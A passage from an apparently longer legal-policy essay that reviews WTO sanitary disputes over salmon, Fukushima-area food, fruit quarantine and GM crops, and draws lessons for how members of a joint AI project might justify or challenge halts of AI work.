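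Australia also complained that the panel had ignored diseases that Pacific salmon might carry but that scientists had not detected in them. The Appellate Body found that the panel had considered some of these diseases. It added that if undetected diseases counted against salmon, they would also have to count against herring and ornamental fish, and that this would make the comparison highly speculative and probably not change the result. By the same reasoning, a member that stopped a joint AI project over a capability it suspected but had not observed would also have to say what it suspected of the models its own companies were training.

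### The signs of a disguised restriction

An arbitrary difference does not prove a disguised restriction, so the panel looked for further signs. It identified three "warning signals":

- the differences in protection were arbitrary;
- they were also large, with a complete ban on salmon and free entry for the other fish;
- the ban had no proper risk assessment behind it.

It then added three "additional factors":

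- Australia discriminated between salmon and the other fish;
- its officials had changed their recommendation between the draft and final reports without explaining why;
- it might not control the movement of salmon products inside Australia as strictly as it controlled imports.

The Appellate Body removed discrimination between products from the list because that sign repeated the point about arbitrary differences. It accepted the other five signs and held that together they showed a disguised restriction. These five signs are not fully independent. Australia argued, with some justification, that the size of the difference also repeated the point about arbitrary differences, but the Appellate Body thought the contrast between a ban and free entry was large enough to count separately. It also said that the doubts about controls inside Australia carried little weight.

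That leaves the change of recommendation and the missing risk assessment as the most important additional evidence. The panel suggested that the change "might well have been inspired by domestic pressures" to protect Australian salmon producers. Australia called this speculation about lobbying and said that no state has to follow a draft. The Appellate Body agreed that a state may depart from a draft, but thought an unexplained reversal could still count alongside other evidence. The final report was more cautious than the draft, and officials could have had honest reasons for that, but the change was suspicious because they didn't explain it. Members of a joint AI project could obtain similar evidence by requiring each other to keep drafts of safety assessments and explain any reversal. However, evaluators who expected other governments to read their drafts might be less willing to write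 down a reassuring first impression.

The Appellate Body probably put too much weight on the missing risk assessment. It called a failure under Article 5.1 a "strong indication" that a measure is not really about health. But Europe's hormone ban had failed the same test, and the Appellate Body had declined to infer protectionism in that case. If a poor assessment were strong evidence of a pretext, almost every state that lost under Article 5.1 would also be suspected of bad faith. The panel was more careful, stressing that this failure could not be enough by itself.

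### Whether a milder measure would have worked

Canada also argued that the ban breached Article 5.6 because a less trade-restrictive measure would have achieved Australia's appropriate level of protection.

The panel assumed that the ban showed how much protection Australia wanted. The Appellate Body rejected this, because the level of protection is an objective and the measure is only an instrument for reaching it. The ban allowed zero risk, while Australia had consistently said that it wanted very low risk. An alternative therefore had to meet Australia's stated objective, even if it protected less completely than the ban. The Appellate Body added in a footnote that a measure stricter than the state's declared objective could break the rule that measures must be necessary.

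The Appellate Body reversed the finding against Australia under Article 5.6, but it could not decide whether any of the alternatives was good enough, because Australian officials had never properly compared their effects and the panel had tested them against the wrong standard. Australia thus lost under Article 5.1 because its risk assessment was poor, but the same flaw helped it under Article 5.6. A joint AI project that wanted to use such a test would need someone other than the halting member to evaluate the alternatives.

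The Appellate Body found that the treaty implicitly requires a state to define its level of protection. The definition need not be a number, but it must be precise enough for Article 5.6 to be applied. If a state gives no such definition, a panel may infer the level from the measure. A later dispute over Korea's definition tested this rule.

*The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines* (Taylor 2000) records that Australia lifted the ban on 19 July 1999 and issued new import rules, which Canada also challenged. A letter of 16 May 2000, reproduced in *Dispute Settlement* (2000), confirms that the two governments then settled.

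### Food from the area around Fukushima

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011 released large amounts of radioactive caesium and iodine, and much smaller amounts of strontium and plutonium. Korea already tested samples from every consignment of Japanese food for caesium and iodine. In 2011 it required additional tests for other radioactive substances in most foods other than fish and livestock products, and in 2012 it banned pollock from one Japanese prefecture and cod from five. In September 2013 it banned all fishery products from eight prefectures and extended the additional tests to fish and livestock products.

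Japan requested consultations in May 2015, according to SeafoodSource's *WTO appellate body upholds Korean restrictions on Japanese food imports*. It argued mainly that Korea's measures were more restrictive than required (Article 5.6) and discriminated against Japanese food (Article 2.3). It did not ask the panel to decide whether Korea had a risk assessment or sufficient scientific evidence, which made this the first SPS dispute without such a claim. The panel still had to consult experts on how much contamination there was and what it would do to people, although Japan's choice of claims may have looked like a way to avoid a long argument about radiation science.

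In February 2018 the panel mostly agreed with Japan. It accepted that the 2011 tests and the 2012 bans were no more restrictive than required when Korea introduced them. There was too little data in 2011, and in 2012 Japan itself considered the cod and pollock unsafe to sell. But by September 2015, when the WTO set up the panel, contamination had fallen and the measures were no longer justified. The panel found the 2013 measures unlawful from the start, except for the ban on cod from Fukushima and Ibaraki, the two prefectures where Japan still restricted its distribution.

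### Korea's three-part level of protection

Korea told the panel that it wanted to keep radioactivity in its people's food at the levels found in the ordinary environment when there has been no major nuclear accident. It also wanted those levels to be "as low as reasonably achievable" (a radiation safety principle known as ALARA) and the resulting dose to be below 1 millisievert, a unit of radiation dose to the body, per year. One of the panel's experts considered 1 millisievert a year a minor addition to the dose people already receive.

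Japan proposed that Korea test only for caesium and reject food whose caesium radioactivity exceeded 100 becquerels per kilogram. Korea already used this limit, which was ten times stricter than the international guideline. The plant had released far more caesium than strontium or plutonium, and the experts agreed that food below the caesium limit would also contain very little of the other substances. Japan calculated that a consumer would receive at most 0.94 millisieverts a year. The panel accepted that the annual dose would stay below 1 millisievert even if Koreans ate only Japanese food. Before the accident, Japanese products had made up only 0.37% of the Korean food market.

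The panel therefore decided that caesium testing would achieve Korea's level of protection. In *Korea* (11 April 2019), the WTO's Appellate Body reversed this finding because the panel had accepted all three parts of Korea's definition but assessed caesium testing against only one, the 1-millisievert limit. A dose of 0.94 millisieverts is below that limit, but it might not be as low as reasonably achievable, or as low as it would have been without the accident. The panel had found that the dose would probably be "significantly lower" than 1 millisievert, but had not explained how this satisfied the other two parts.

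With proper reasons, the panel could have found that ALARA was too vague to serve as a level of protection, or that the numerical limit already took account of it. The panel had evidence, which Korea itself had cited, that ALARA describes a process and not a particular level of exposure. It also noted in a footnote that Korea had not shown that its three-part definition existed before the dispute. But the panel made neither finding, and the Appellate Body left open whether Korea's definition amounted to anything more than a dose below 1 millisievert.

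A member of a joint AI project could easily adopt a similar phrase, such as keeping the risk of catastrophe as low as reasonably achievable. The other members could hardly prove that an alternative to a halt met this standard, because one more precaution is nearly always possible. Engineers use the phrase in good faith, but it makes a pretext harder to expose. It would be safer to define the standard in writing before the project begins than to rely on a definition that a government's lawyers produce after a halt.

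### Whether conditions in Japan were similar

Japan's claim of discrimination under Article 2.3 depended on showing that conditions in Japan were similar to those in other countries. Japan said the relevant condition was contamination of the food. Korea said it also included the environment in Japan, where the damaged plant was still a source of contamination. The panel's experts thought measurements of the food mattered more than estimates of what the reactor might still leak. The panel found that most food from Japan and from elsewhere could contain caesium below the 100-becquerel limit, and concluded that the conditions were similar.

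The Appellate Body reversed this finding too. It held that a panel must consider conditions in the exporting country that could affect the food, even if they have not yet shown up in the products. The panel had acknowledged that nuclear tests and earlier accidents had spread radioactivity around the world, but had not properly considered whether contamination might be greater near a recent accident. It had also treated the potential for contamination as equivalent to a measurement below the limit. One of its experts had said that Japanese food was likely to contain more caesium than other food, though both would be far below 100 becquerels. The panel needed to explain why that difference did not matter.

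The Appellate Body also reversed the finding of a disguised restriction, because the panel had based it entirely on the finding of discrimination. Japan had also cited statements by Korean officials that it said revealed protectionist intent. The panel had decided it did not need to examine them, so neither tribunal ruled on the only direct evidence of motive in the case.

The panel had also found that Korea's measures did not qualify as provisional measures under Article 5.7. Because Japan had made no claim under that article, the Appellate Body ruled that the panel had exceeded its mandate and that these findings had no legal effect. The case therefore gives no binding answer on how long a government may rely on insufficient evidence after an unprecedented accident. Korea lost only on transparency, because it had not published the full details of its measures.

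### The argument over the ruling

Japan's foreign minister, Taro Kono, called the restrictions "meaningless" and said the ruling had confirmed that Japanese food was safe, according to FoodNavigator-Asia's *‘Meaningless restrictions’* (2019). This overstated the result, since the Appellate Body had expressly declined to give a view on the panel's assessment of contamination. The Appellate Body also did not find the Korean measures lawful. It only reversed the panel's reasoning, so the measures stayed in force.

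Several trade lawyers criticised the Appellate Body's ruling in the Korean case for leaving the main dispute unresolved. In the salmon case, the Appellate Body had tried to complete the analysis under Article 5.6 and explained why it could not. In the Korean case, it had extensive findings and the experts agreed on much, but it said only that it would not address whether the evidence showed similar conditions under Article 2.3. Critics also objected that a respondent could now benefit from a panel's mistake, and could claim a stricter level of protection during a dispute than its actual measures reflected. Some argued that the numerical limit should have been decisive, as is normal in radiation protection.

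Defenders replied that the Appellate Body had only held the panel to the panel's own account of Korea's objective, and that Korea had not asked it to complete the analysis under Article 5.6. They also thought a state may reasonably want more than a numerical limit after a nuclear accident, when some of the danger may not yet appear in food samples. One suggestion was that a tribunal should accept such additional aims only if they have a rational basis. Other scholars blamed Japan for leaving out the claims about scientific evidence, and guessed that the Appellate Body wanted to discourage other states from doing the same, though its report doesn't give that reason.

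The panel did make errors, as the defence argues, but the defence does not convincingly justify ending the case there. Korea could keep its bans without having to show that they satisfied the treaty. If a joint AI project gave its appeal tribunal the same limited powers, a member could prolong a halt merely by finding a flaw in the first decision. To prevent this, the tribunal would need the power to establish the missing facts or send the case back.

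### Where the comparison breaks down

The panel in the Korean case had found an inconsistency similar to Australia's treatment of bait herring. Korea did not require the additional border tests for some products from other countries, even though scientists had detected more radioactivity in them than in Japanese products. It also applied the fish bans according to the fishing vessel's nationality or the processing plant's location, regardless of where the fish came from or how contaminated it was. These facts made the measures look arbitrary, but the Appellate Body did not consider them because it had already rejected the panel's finding that conditions were similar.

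Japan might have done better under Article 5.5, which it did not invoke. In the salmon case, one shared disease was enough for a comparison, whereas Article 2.3 required the panel to consider conditions in whole countries. If a halt clause copied Article 2.3, a member that halted the shared project but tolerated an equally capable model at home could argue that its own laboratories were more secure or its staff more careful. This could be true, but the other members would need access to those laboratories to check. Under a rule closer to Article 5.5, the comparison would start from the shared danger, and the halting member would have to justify treating the two models differently.

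Either rule requires a comparable case. Australia was vulnerable because it imported many kinds of fish, but a government without an advanced AI industry may have no similar work of its own. If the danger first appears in the project's largest model, there may be no comparable system anywhere. A member could then call a halt on a pretext without acting inconsistently.

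## Japan's fruit quarantine cases: when a provisional measure is allowed

In the Fukushima dispute, the Appellate Body set aside the panel's findings on Article 5.7, which lets a state act before the science is complete. It had already interpreted that article in two disputes that the United States brought against Japan over fruit. Japan lost the first in 1999 because it had not done the research that a provisional measure requires, and it lost the second in 2003 because scientists had already done so much good research that the measure could not count as provisional.

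### Separate tests for every variety

To keep out codling moth, whose larvae bore into apples and other fruit, Japan banned apples, cherries, peaches (including nectarines), walnuts, apricots, pears, plums and quince from the United States and some other countries. An exporting country could get the ban lifted for a product by proposing a treatment that protected Japan equally well and proving that it worked. In practice this meant fumigating the fruit with methyl bromide, a toxic gas, sometimes with cold storage as well. According to the WTO Appellate Body's report *Japan* (1999), Japanese guidelines from 1987 called for one set of tests to open the market to a product and more tests for each further variety, so an exporter who had shown that the gas killed the moth on one variety of apple had to run new tests for the next.

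The United States accepted that it had to prove the treatment worked, and objected only to proving it again for every variety. It requested consultations on 7 April 1997, according to the panel's report, available online as the WTO's *Japan* (2017). Testing was slow because each fruit has one harvest a year and the tests came in two rounds. Dr Ducom, one of three experts who advised the panel, estimated that the process could take at least three or four years, including time to breed the insects and get official approval.

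Japan justified the rule by arguing that fruit absorbs some of the gas, leaving less to kill the insects. If varieties absorb different amounts, a dose strong enough for one apple might be too weak for another. Japan relied on six studies, some of which produced different results for different varieties. The experts did not dispute these results, but they told the WTO panel that many other things could explain them, such as leaks in the fumigation chamber, the ripeness of the fruit and natural differences between insects. The researchers had designed the studies to comply with Japan's rule, and none examined whether the rule was needed. All three experts agreed that variety might matter in theory but that nobody had shown it did.

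The panel ruled against Japan in October 1998, finding that its rule lacked scientific support, restricted trade more than necessary and had never been published. The panel made no finding of protectionism, though in The Japan Times' *WTO sides with U.S. in apple trade dispute* (1998), the US Trade Representative's office praised the WTO for being able to recognise "thinly veiled protectionist measures".

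### The rational relationship test

Japan argued that a measure should violate Article 2.2, which requires "sufficient scientific evidence", only if the evidence for it was "patently" insufficient. The Appellate Body disagreed, partly because Article 5.7 already gives states a limited exemption from Article 2.2. If almost any evidence satisfied Article 2.2, no state would need the exemption or have to accept the duties that come with it.

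The Appellate Body held that "sufficient" requires a "rational or objective relationship" between the measure and the evidence. Whether there is one depends on the circumstances, including the nature of the measure and the quality and quantity of the evidence. This is close to the test in the hormone ruling, where the results of a risk assessment had to reasonably support the ban. Japan's studies were about the right insects, gas and fruit, but Japan failed the Appellate Body's test because the studies gave no good reason to think that a treatment approved for one variety would not work on another.

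The United States did not have to prove that one treatment would work on every variety. Ducom thought that claim, which included future varieties, was no more scientific than Japan's view, and he compared it to intuition. The panel therefore declined to find that testing each product once would give Japan the protection it wanted. The United States still won under Article 2.2 because Japan's rule needed scientific support.

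The panel had also identified its own milder alternative, measuring how much gas each variety absorbs. The Appellate Body reversed this finding because the United States had not argued for that alternative, and a panel may not use its experts to make a case that the complainant has not made. If a joint AI project adopted the same rule, members who wanted to resume work would have to propose a suitable safeguard themselves, even if the tribunal's experts could see a better one.

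Neither side had any studies on apricots, pears, plums or quince, so the panel concluded that it could not find the evidence for Japan's rule insufficient. The United States complained that this required it to prove a negative, and Brazil, a third party, said the panel's approach seemed to reward Japan for having no evidence. The Appellate Body avoided that result by turning to Article 5.1. Japan's 1996 risk assessment did not mention varietal testing or any other measure that might reduce the risk, so the rule was unlawful for these fruits too.

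### Four conditions for a provisional measure

Japan's fallback argument was that the testing rule was a provisional measure. The Appellate Body found four conditions in the two sentences of Article 5.7. A state may adopt a provisional measure only if:

1. the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient; and
2. the state acts on the basis of the available pertinent information.

It may keep the measure only if it also:

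3. seeks the additional information necessary for a more objective assessment of the risk; and
4. reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A measure that fails any one of the conditions is inconsistent with Article 5.7. The panel therefore went straight to the duties to research and review, without deciding whether the evidence on fruit varieties was insufficient. Japan objected that a state should qualify for the exemption once it meets the conditions for adopting a measure. The Appellate Body replied that Article 2.2 refers to the whole of Article 5.7, and that the words "in such circumstances" link the two sentences of Article 5.7.

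Japan said it was already gathering information, because each variety it successfully imported added to its experience. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that Article 5.7 prescribes no method of research and requires a state only to look for an answer, not to find one. However, the information must help the state assess the risk in question. Japan's information did not address whether differences between varieties change how well the treatment works, since imports that had already passed a varietal test could hardly show what would happen without the test.

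How long a period is reasonable depends on the case, including how hard the missing information is to get. The panel's experts had said that researchers could find out fairly easily whether variety mattered, for instance by measuring how much gas different varieties absorb. The duty to review had existed only since the SPS Agreement took effect in January 1995. The Appellate Body agreed that Japan had taken too long, even though the period was no longer than Ducom's estimate for getting a single new variety approved.

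These duties would suit a halt in a joint AI project fairly well. A member that stopped a training run because it suspected a dangerous capability would have to test for that capability, not just continue its general monitoring of AI. If the decisive test took three weeks, a review after a year would be too late. But a halt could also prevent the testing if it cut off access to the model or the computers needed to run it. Japan did not face this problem with fruit.

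### Apples and fire blight

The second dispute concerned fire blight, a bacterial disease that kills the flowers, shoots and twigs of apple and pear trees. Scientists first reported it in New York State in 1793, and it has since reached New Zealand, much of Europe and the Mediterranean. Japan said it had never had the disease, and the United States accepted this for the purposes of the case.

Japan admitted American apples only from designated orchards in Washington and Oregon. Each orchard had to be free of fire blight and surrounded by a 500-metre buffer zone, and one diseased tree in the orchard or the buffer zone disqualified it. Officials had to inspect both at least three times a year, and again after a severe storm. Growers had to disinfect the apples and harvesting containers with chlorine and keep fruit for Japan separate from other fruit. The WTO Appellate Body's report, *Japan*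 (2003), lists ten requirements in all, which the panel treated as a single measure.

The United States argued that it exported only mature apples without symptoms of disease, and that these do not spread fire blight. The panel went through the steps by which the disease could travel from an American orchard to a Japanese tree:

- Nobody had established that mature, symptomless apples could be infected, and the evidence did not support the idea that they carry the bacteria inside them without becoming ill.
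- Bacteria were very rarely present on the surface of such apples.
- Immature apples could be infected, and bacteria in an infected apple could survive handling, storage and transport.
- The bacteria would then have to get from the imported apple to a host plant, which was unlikely and which no experiment had shown.

The panel concluded that the risk was negligible and that Japan's measure was "clearly disproportionate" to it. It therefore found no rational or objective relationship between the measure and the evidence, which meant Japan had violated Article 2.2. The Appellate Body upheld this conclusion, but said that dividing a risk into steps was only one way to apply the test and might not suit every case.

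The phrase "clearly disproportionate" is hard to reconcile with a state's right to choose zero risk, because the panel had accepted that it could not exclude a slight risk of contamination. A stronger reason for the result is that several of Japan's requirements did nothing useful about the remaining risk. Even a government that accepts no risk needs some reason to think its precautions reduce it. For example, there was no scientific case for a buffer zone of any size, because researchers had not found the bacteria in mature apples picked from diseased trees or from trees beside them.

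The panel's findings also dealt almost entirely with likelihood. That may be reasonable for a plant disease, but an AI tribunal that did the same could undervalue a small chance of a catastrophe. The tribunal would have to consider how bad the harm would be before calling a halt disproportionate.

### Why Japan's cautious reading did not prevail

Japan argued that the panel should have assessed the evidence in light of Japan's own approach to risk instead of following the experts. Fire blight had crossed oceans, trade was growing quickly, and scientists still did not know how the disease had travelled. Japan drew a cautious conclusion from this and thought the panel should have respected it.

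The WTO's Appellate Body rejected Japan's argument that panels should give priority to the importing state's view of the evidence. As in the hormone case, it held that a panel need not simply accept the government's conclusions. Panels have discretion to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and may consult experts in doing so. Japan's rule would have taken that discretion away. Japan could still choose a high level of protection, but this did not entitle it to decide what the evidence showed.

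The United States also did not have to refute every conceivable way in which apples might carry fire blight. It only had to present a case about the apples it normally exported. Japan could answer that diseased fruit might arrive through mistakes or illegal shipments, and one expert confirmed that inspections are rarely completely effective, but Japan had to prove its claim. Its only evidence about American export controls was that inspectors in Taiwan had found codling moth larvae in a shipment of apples from Washington, which did not show that apples infected with fire blight had ever reached Japan.

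In an AI dispute, this would stop the halting member from being the final judge of its own test results. It would also protect that member's right to raise dangers the others had left out, such as theft of the model, if it had some evidence for them.

### Insufficient evidence and scientific uncertainty

Japan again relied on Article 5.7 as a fallback, in case the panel found too little evidence to support the measure. The panel rejected the argument because scientists had studied fire blight for 200 years, and the many good studies of apples described the risk as negligible. Japan replied that the panel had considered the evidence on the disease in general, when it should have considered whether evidence on a particular risk was lacking.

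The Appellate Body thought the contrast between general and specific evidence was irrelevant. Evidence can only be "relevant" or "insufficient" for some purpose, and the rest of Article 5 shows that the purpose is assessing risk. Article 5.1 requires a risk assessment, and Article 5.7 requires a state to seek information for "a more objective assessment of risk". Evidence is therefore insufficient if it does not allow a state to assess the risk adequately, "in quantitative or qualitative terms". For fire blight, that meant evaluating how likely the disease was to enter Japan, establish itself and spread. There was enough evidence to do this, including on the specific questions Japan had raised about bacteria inside mature apples and how they might reach a host plant.

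This definition stops a state from using Article 5.7 merely because it dislikes what the evidence shows. Good studies that find a danger negligible are sufficient for a risk assessment, even if they don't support a strict measure. The United States had made this point in the 1999 dispute, arguing that a state whose risk assessment does not justify a measure should not be free to adopt the same measure "provisionally".

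Japan then distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. New uncertainty arises when someone identifies a risk about which there is little or no reliable evidence. Unresolved uncertainty remains when scientists have studied a risk for a long time without settling it. Japan put fire blight in the second category and argued that Article 5.7 should cover both. The Appellate Body replied that the treaty refers to insufficient evidence, not scientific uncertainty, and that these concepts are "not interchangeable".

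Japan's argument led the Appellate Body to clarify Article 5.7 in a way that helps other states. The panel had said that the article was meant for situations with "little, or no, reliable evidence". Japan read this as excluding any subject that scientists had studied extensively. The Appellate Body stressed the word "reliable" and said that a state can still use Article 5.7 if extensive research has not produced reliable or conclusive results. Some unresolved uncertainty therefore qualifies, but Japan lost because the experts had strong and growing confidence in the evidence on apples.

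For AI, the number of published papers would therefore matter less than whether they allow anyone to assess the danger of continuing the work. A member could not rely on general uncertainty about advanced AI if good tests had already answered the question it was worried about. If the tests gave unreliable or contradictory results, the member might qualify for a provisional halt, however many tests there were. The Appellate Body did not say in this case how evidence that was once sufficient can become insufficient, a question that came up in the second hormone dispute.

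### Four new studies and a second defeat

Japan had until 30 June 2004 to comply. On that day it reduced the buffer zone from 500 metres to about ten metres and the inspections from three a year to one. It kept most of the other requirements and produced four new studies to justify them. The United States challenged the revised measure, and the case went back to the original panel. Its report, the WTO's *Japan* (2005), notes that American growers had exported no apples to Japan since 2002.

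In one study, researchers tagged fire blight bacteria with genes that make them glow and got them into mature apples through the cut stem. The panel's experts saw no evidence that bacteria enter apples this way in an orchard. In a second study, the bacteria survived for months in cold storage, but the researchers had first kept the infected apples at 25°C for nine days, conditions that suit the bacteria and do not occur in commercial storage.

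A third study tried to show that flies could carry the disease from a discarded apple to a host plant. The researchers gave the flies no choice about where to go and removed natural obstacles such as sunlight and drying, but they still did not show that the flies caused an infection. Other scientists had trapped insects in a real orchard and found no fire blight bacteria on them. The fourth study calculated the probability that imported fruit would spread the disease, but it relied on the other studies, so it had the same weaknesses.

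The hormone ruling allows a government to follow a minority scientific opinion, but Japan could not defend the studies on that ground. The panel accepted that they were scientific and said that it would not reject them for departing from the mainstream, but it found that they did not support Japan's conclusion about what would happen in real conditions. Japan's new risk assessment depended on the studies, so the panel found that it did not satisfy Article 5.1 either. The same reasoning would be a serious obstacle for a member that halted AI work because a model had misbehaved in an artificial test, since the member would have to explain why the same behaviour was likely in actual use.

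In the original case, the experts had advised against exporting apples from severely diseased orchards, and Japan cited this advice to support its inspections. When the panel asked them about it again, they explained that the advice mainly reflected good commercial practice, since such orchards produce few saleable apples. The panel decided that the advice did not justify the inspections. AI evaluators often recommend care in similarly broad terms, so a tribunal would need to ask whether they meant that a particular danger was likely or were only describing good practice.

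The WTO panel found under Article 5.6 that Japan could achieve its level of protection with much less effect on trade by admitting only mature, symptomless American apples. Japan could still check that the apples met this standard, require a certificate that they were free of fire blight, and have its own officials confirm the certificate.

### Whether unperformed research should end the measure

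Under the 1999 ruling, a provisional measure loses the protection of Article 5.7 if the state does not do the research. Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, disagrees with this consequence. If a state has real grounds for concern but too little evidence for a risk assessment, and does not look for more, he argues that it has broken its duty to do research. A tribunal should then, in his view, order the research and leave the protective measure in place.

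Lang begins with the text of Article 5.7. Under its first sentence, a state "may" provisionally adopt measures where evidence is insufficient. Under the second, which begins "In such circumstances", states "shall" seek more information and review the measure. He reads this as a right followed by separate duties. If the negotiators had wanted a conditional right, they could have written that a state may act "provided that" it does the research.

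His other arguments concern the results of the Appellate Body's approach. A measure can become unlawful even though the danger that justified it has not lessened. A state that loses a case may also not know how to comply. Japan learned in 1999 that it had failed to do the research, but not whether the evidence had been insufficient in the first place, so it could not tell whether doing the research would have made its rule lawful. Finally, a state that loses the protection of Article 5.7 must satisfy Article 5.1, which is impossible if the evidence is too thin for a risk assessment.

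The contrast between "may" and "shall" gives Lang's reading some support, but the wording as a whole supports it less than he suggests. Article 2.2 forbids a state to *maintain* a measure without sufficient evidence "except as provided for" in Article 5.7, and that article provides for research and review as well as adoption. A state that keeps its measure without research or review is not obviously acting as the article provides. The right itself is also only to adopt a measure "provisionally", and it is difficult to call a measure provisional if nobody is trying to find out whether it should continue. The Appellate Body's reading seems to fit the text slightly better, though it gave little explanation for it.

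Lang's point about impossible demands is stronger, because the Appellate Body's approach works badly for a state that had good reason to act and then neglected its research. But his solution has a practical weakness. The United States had warned in the 1999 dispute that if the exemption did not depend on research and review, states could keep provisional measures indefinitely and Article 2.2 would be "drained of content". Lang replies that a state would still have to show that the evidence was insufficient and it had acted on the information available. Those safeguards are weakest when the state itself neglects the research, because its inaction helps to keep the evidence insufficient. Lang accepts that better supervision might be necessary, but WTO panels are not set up to supervise a research programme.

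A joint AI project could supervise the research more easily because it would have its own scientists and computers. It could order the tests and keep the halt in place while they ran, as Lang proposes, so that dangerous work would not restart just because a government had missed a deadline. But if the halting member refused to allow the tests or withheld the data they needed, continuing the halt because tests had been ordered would let that member control how long it lasted. The Appellate Body's stricter rule would make more sense in that case.

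## The European moratorium on genetically modified crops: halting by not deciding

In the late 1990s the EC stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes have been altered to resist insects or survive weedkiller, for example. Unlike Japan's fruit rules, the halt was unwritten. No law ordered it, and the EC denied that it existed. The resulting dispute, *EC–Biotech*, is the closest WTO case to a halt on a new technology.

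The United States and Canada requested consultations on 13 May 2003, and Argentina did so the next day. They challenged the way the EC and its member states applied the EC's approval law, not the law itself. They objected to a general moratorium on approvals, delays to individual products, and bans by individual member states on products the EC had already approved. One panel heard all three complaints and ruled against the EC on each issue, but it judged the moratorium and the delays under one rule and the bans under another.

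### A moratorium that nobody had adopted

The EC had approved nine GM crops before 1998, according to Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, and approved no more between October 1998 and August 2003. The EC argued that a practice with no formal or informal instrument behind it was not a measure that anyone could challenge.

The panel found that a moratorium existed from June 1999 until 29 August 2003, the day the WTO set up the panel. The WTO's case summary, *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, calls the moratorium general because it applied to every pending application, and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it. The European Commission, a group of five member states, or both had prevented approvals by what they did or failed to do.

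Scott's *No lifting of Euro GM ban, yet* reports that in December 2003 an EC committee considered imports of GM maize from the Swiss company Syngenta. Six countries voted for approval, six voted against and three abstained. The committee reached no decision, so the maize stayed off the market although nobody had formally refused it.

### Why the panel asked about delay and not about science

The complainants wanted the EC to produce a risk assessment for the moratorium, as Article 5.1 requires for an SPS measure. The panel held that the moratorium was not an SPS measure, because the EC's decision to postpone final decisions concerned how it ran its approval procedure and did not itself serve to achieve a level of protection. The panel treated the delays to individual products in the same way.

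An application that never gets an answer affects an exporter much as a ban would. But the panel's distinction has some logic, because the EC had not concluded whether these crops were dangerous, so a tribunal had no conclusion to compare with the evidence.

The panel applied Article 8 and Annex C instead, which require states to begin and complete approval procedures "without undue delay". *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (Oliva and Zarrilli, 2007), a note for UNCTAD, explains that the panel took "undue delay" to mean an unjustifiable loss of time, and that the reason for a delay matters more than its length. A state may take as long as it reasonably needs to determine, with adequate confidence, whether a product meets its health requirements.

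The panel considered two possible justifications for the moratorium. One was that the EC's existing law was inadequate and new rules on labelling and tracing GM products were on the way. The panel answered that rules the EC had not yet adopted were not requirements, so the need to check products against them could not justify a delay. If the EC thought such safeguards essential, it could have made them conditions of each approval.

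The other justification was that the science was still developing and called for caution. The panel agreed that a state may be cautious during an approval procedure, but only within reasonable limits, because otherwise caution would "swallow the discipline". It added that a shortage of evidence does not prevent a state from deciding, since the treaty's rules on science provide for that situation. A government with too little evidence can refuse provisionally under Article 5.7 if it meets the article's conditions.

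The panel therefore found that the moratorium had caused undue delay in at least one approval procedure, which was enough for a violation. It then examined 27 individual products and found undue delay in 24 of them (WTO 2006). Oliva and Zarrilli point out that one application for a GM potato had been pending for more than seven years, but the panel did not consider it proven that the delay was undue.

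None of this required a finding about motive. Argentina claimed that the EC treated imported GM crops worse than conventional European ones, but it did not allege that European GM crops were treated any better. The panel said Argentina had not shown that this treatment was due to the crops' foreign origin rather than a perceived difference in safety. A rule against undue delay could likewise let members of a joint AI project object to a stalled decision without accusing anyone of bad faith.

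### Bans on crops the EC had already assessed

EC law let a member state restrict an approved product as a "safeguard". Global Farmer Network counts nine such bans, by Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg. *Whither Science in WTO Dispute Settlement?* (Herwig 2008) cites nine parallel sets of panel findings in its notes, which matches that count. The bans were SPS measures, so they needed scientific support.

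The EC's own scientific committees had already assessed the products favourably, and all the parties accepted these as proper risk assessments. Austria banned T25 maize in April 2000. The Commission sent Austria's reasons to the committee responsible, which replied in November that they contained nothing new that would change its assessment. The panel saw no rational relationship between a complete ban and assessments that had found no evidence that T25 was riskier than ordinary maize.

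Austria had also banned MON 810, a maize that makes its own insecticide, known as Bt toxin. It cited laboratory studies of harm to other insects:

- In one, researchers fed maize pollen to monarch butterfly caterpillars, but the pollen came from a different GM variety.
- In another, lacewings, which eat other insects, drank a liquid containing the toxin and did not eat the plant.
- In a third, the lacewings ate prey raised on GM maize. More of them died, but the researchers drew no conclusions about what would happen in the field.

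The panel accepted that the two lacewing studies might be relevant to a risk assessment, but neither those studies nor the butterfly study evaluated how likely the harm was. Austria's own paper stated that the risk of insects becoming resistant to the toxin could not be "assessed conclusively based on the available data". The panel took this as confirmation that Austria had not assessed the risk.

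That statement was not enough to justify a provisional measure under Article 5.7. The American Society of International Law's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* explains that the EC committees' earlier conclusions showed there was enough evidence for a risk assessment, so the member states could not claim that the evidence was insufficient.

The EC argued that whether evidence is sufficient depends on what the legislator needs to know, so a more cautious government might need better evidence. The panel disagreed, reasoning that scientists can assess a risk without knowing how much of it a government will accept. An adequate assessment also remains adequate even if a particular state finds it imprecise.

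Oliva and Zarrilli worry that, on this reasoning, one state's assessment could take away every other state's right to act provisionally. In a joint AI project, a completed assessment by the project's safety team could end every member's right to a provisional halt, even if some members thought the team's tests were poor. A member that wanted to keep that right would have a reason to obstruct the assessment.

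### Article 5.7 as a right

Canada argued that Article 5.7 was an exception to the duty to have sufficient scientific evidence, so the EC would have had to prove it as a defence. The panel held instead that it is a qualified right, which a state may use as long as it meets the article's conditions. Oliva (2006) notes that no earlier panel had specifically addressed this question.

If Article 5.7 is a right, the main consequence is that the complainant must prove that the measure fails one of the article's conditions. If the measure meets them all, Article 5.1 does not apply and the state needs no full risk assessment. *Genetically modified rules* (Broude, 2007) calls the distinction between rules, exceptions and rights "arcane" and criticises the panel for using it to decide which of the treaty's duties applied.

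The distinction made little difference in the EC's case. The complainants only had to cite the committees' assessments, which created a presumption that the evidence was sufficient, and the EC could not rebut it. The distinction would matter more if a member halted AI work over a danger that nobody had assessed. Members who wanted to resume would have to prove that an adequate assessment was possible, or that the halting member had neglected its duties to do research and review the halt. Independent evaluators with access to the model could supply that proof, but without them a provisional halt would be hard to challenge.

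### Disagreement about how to assess a new technology

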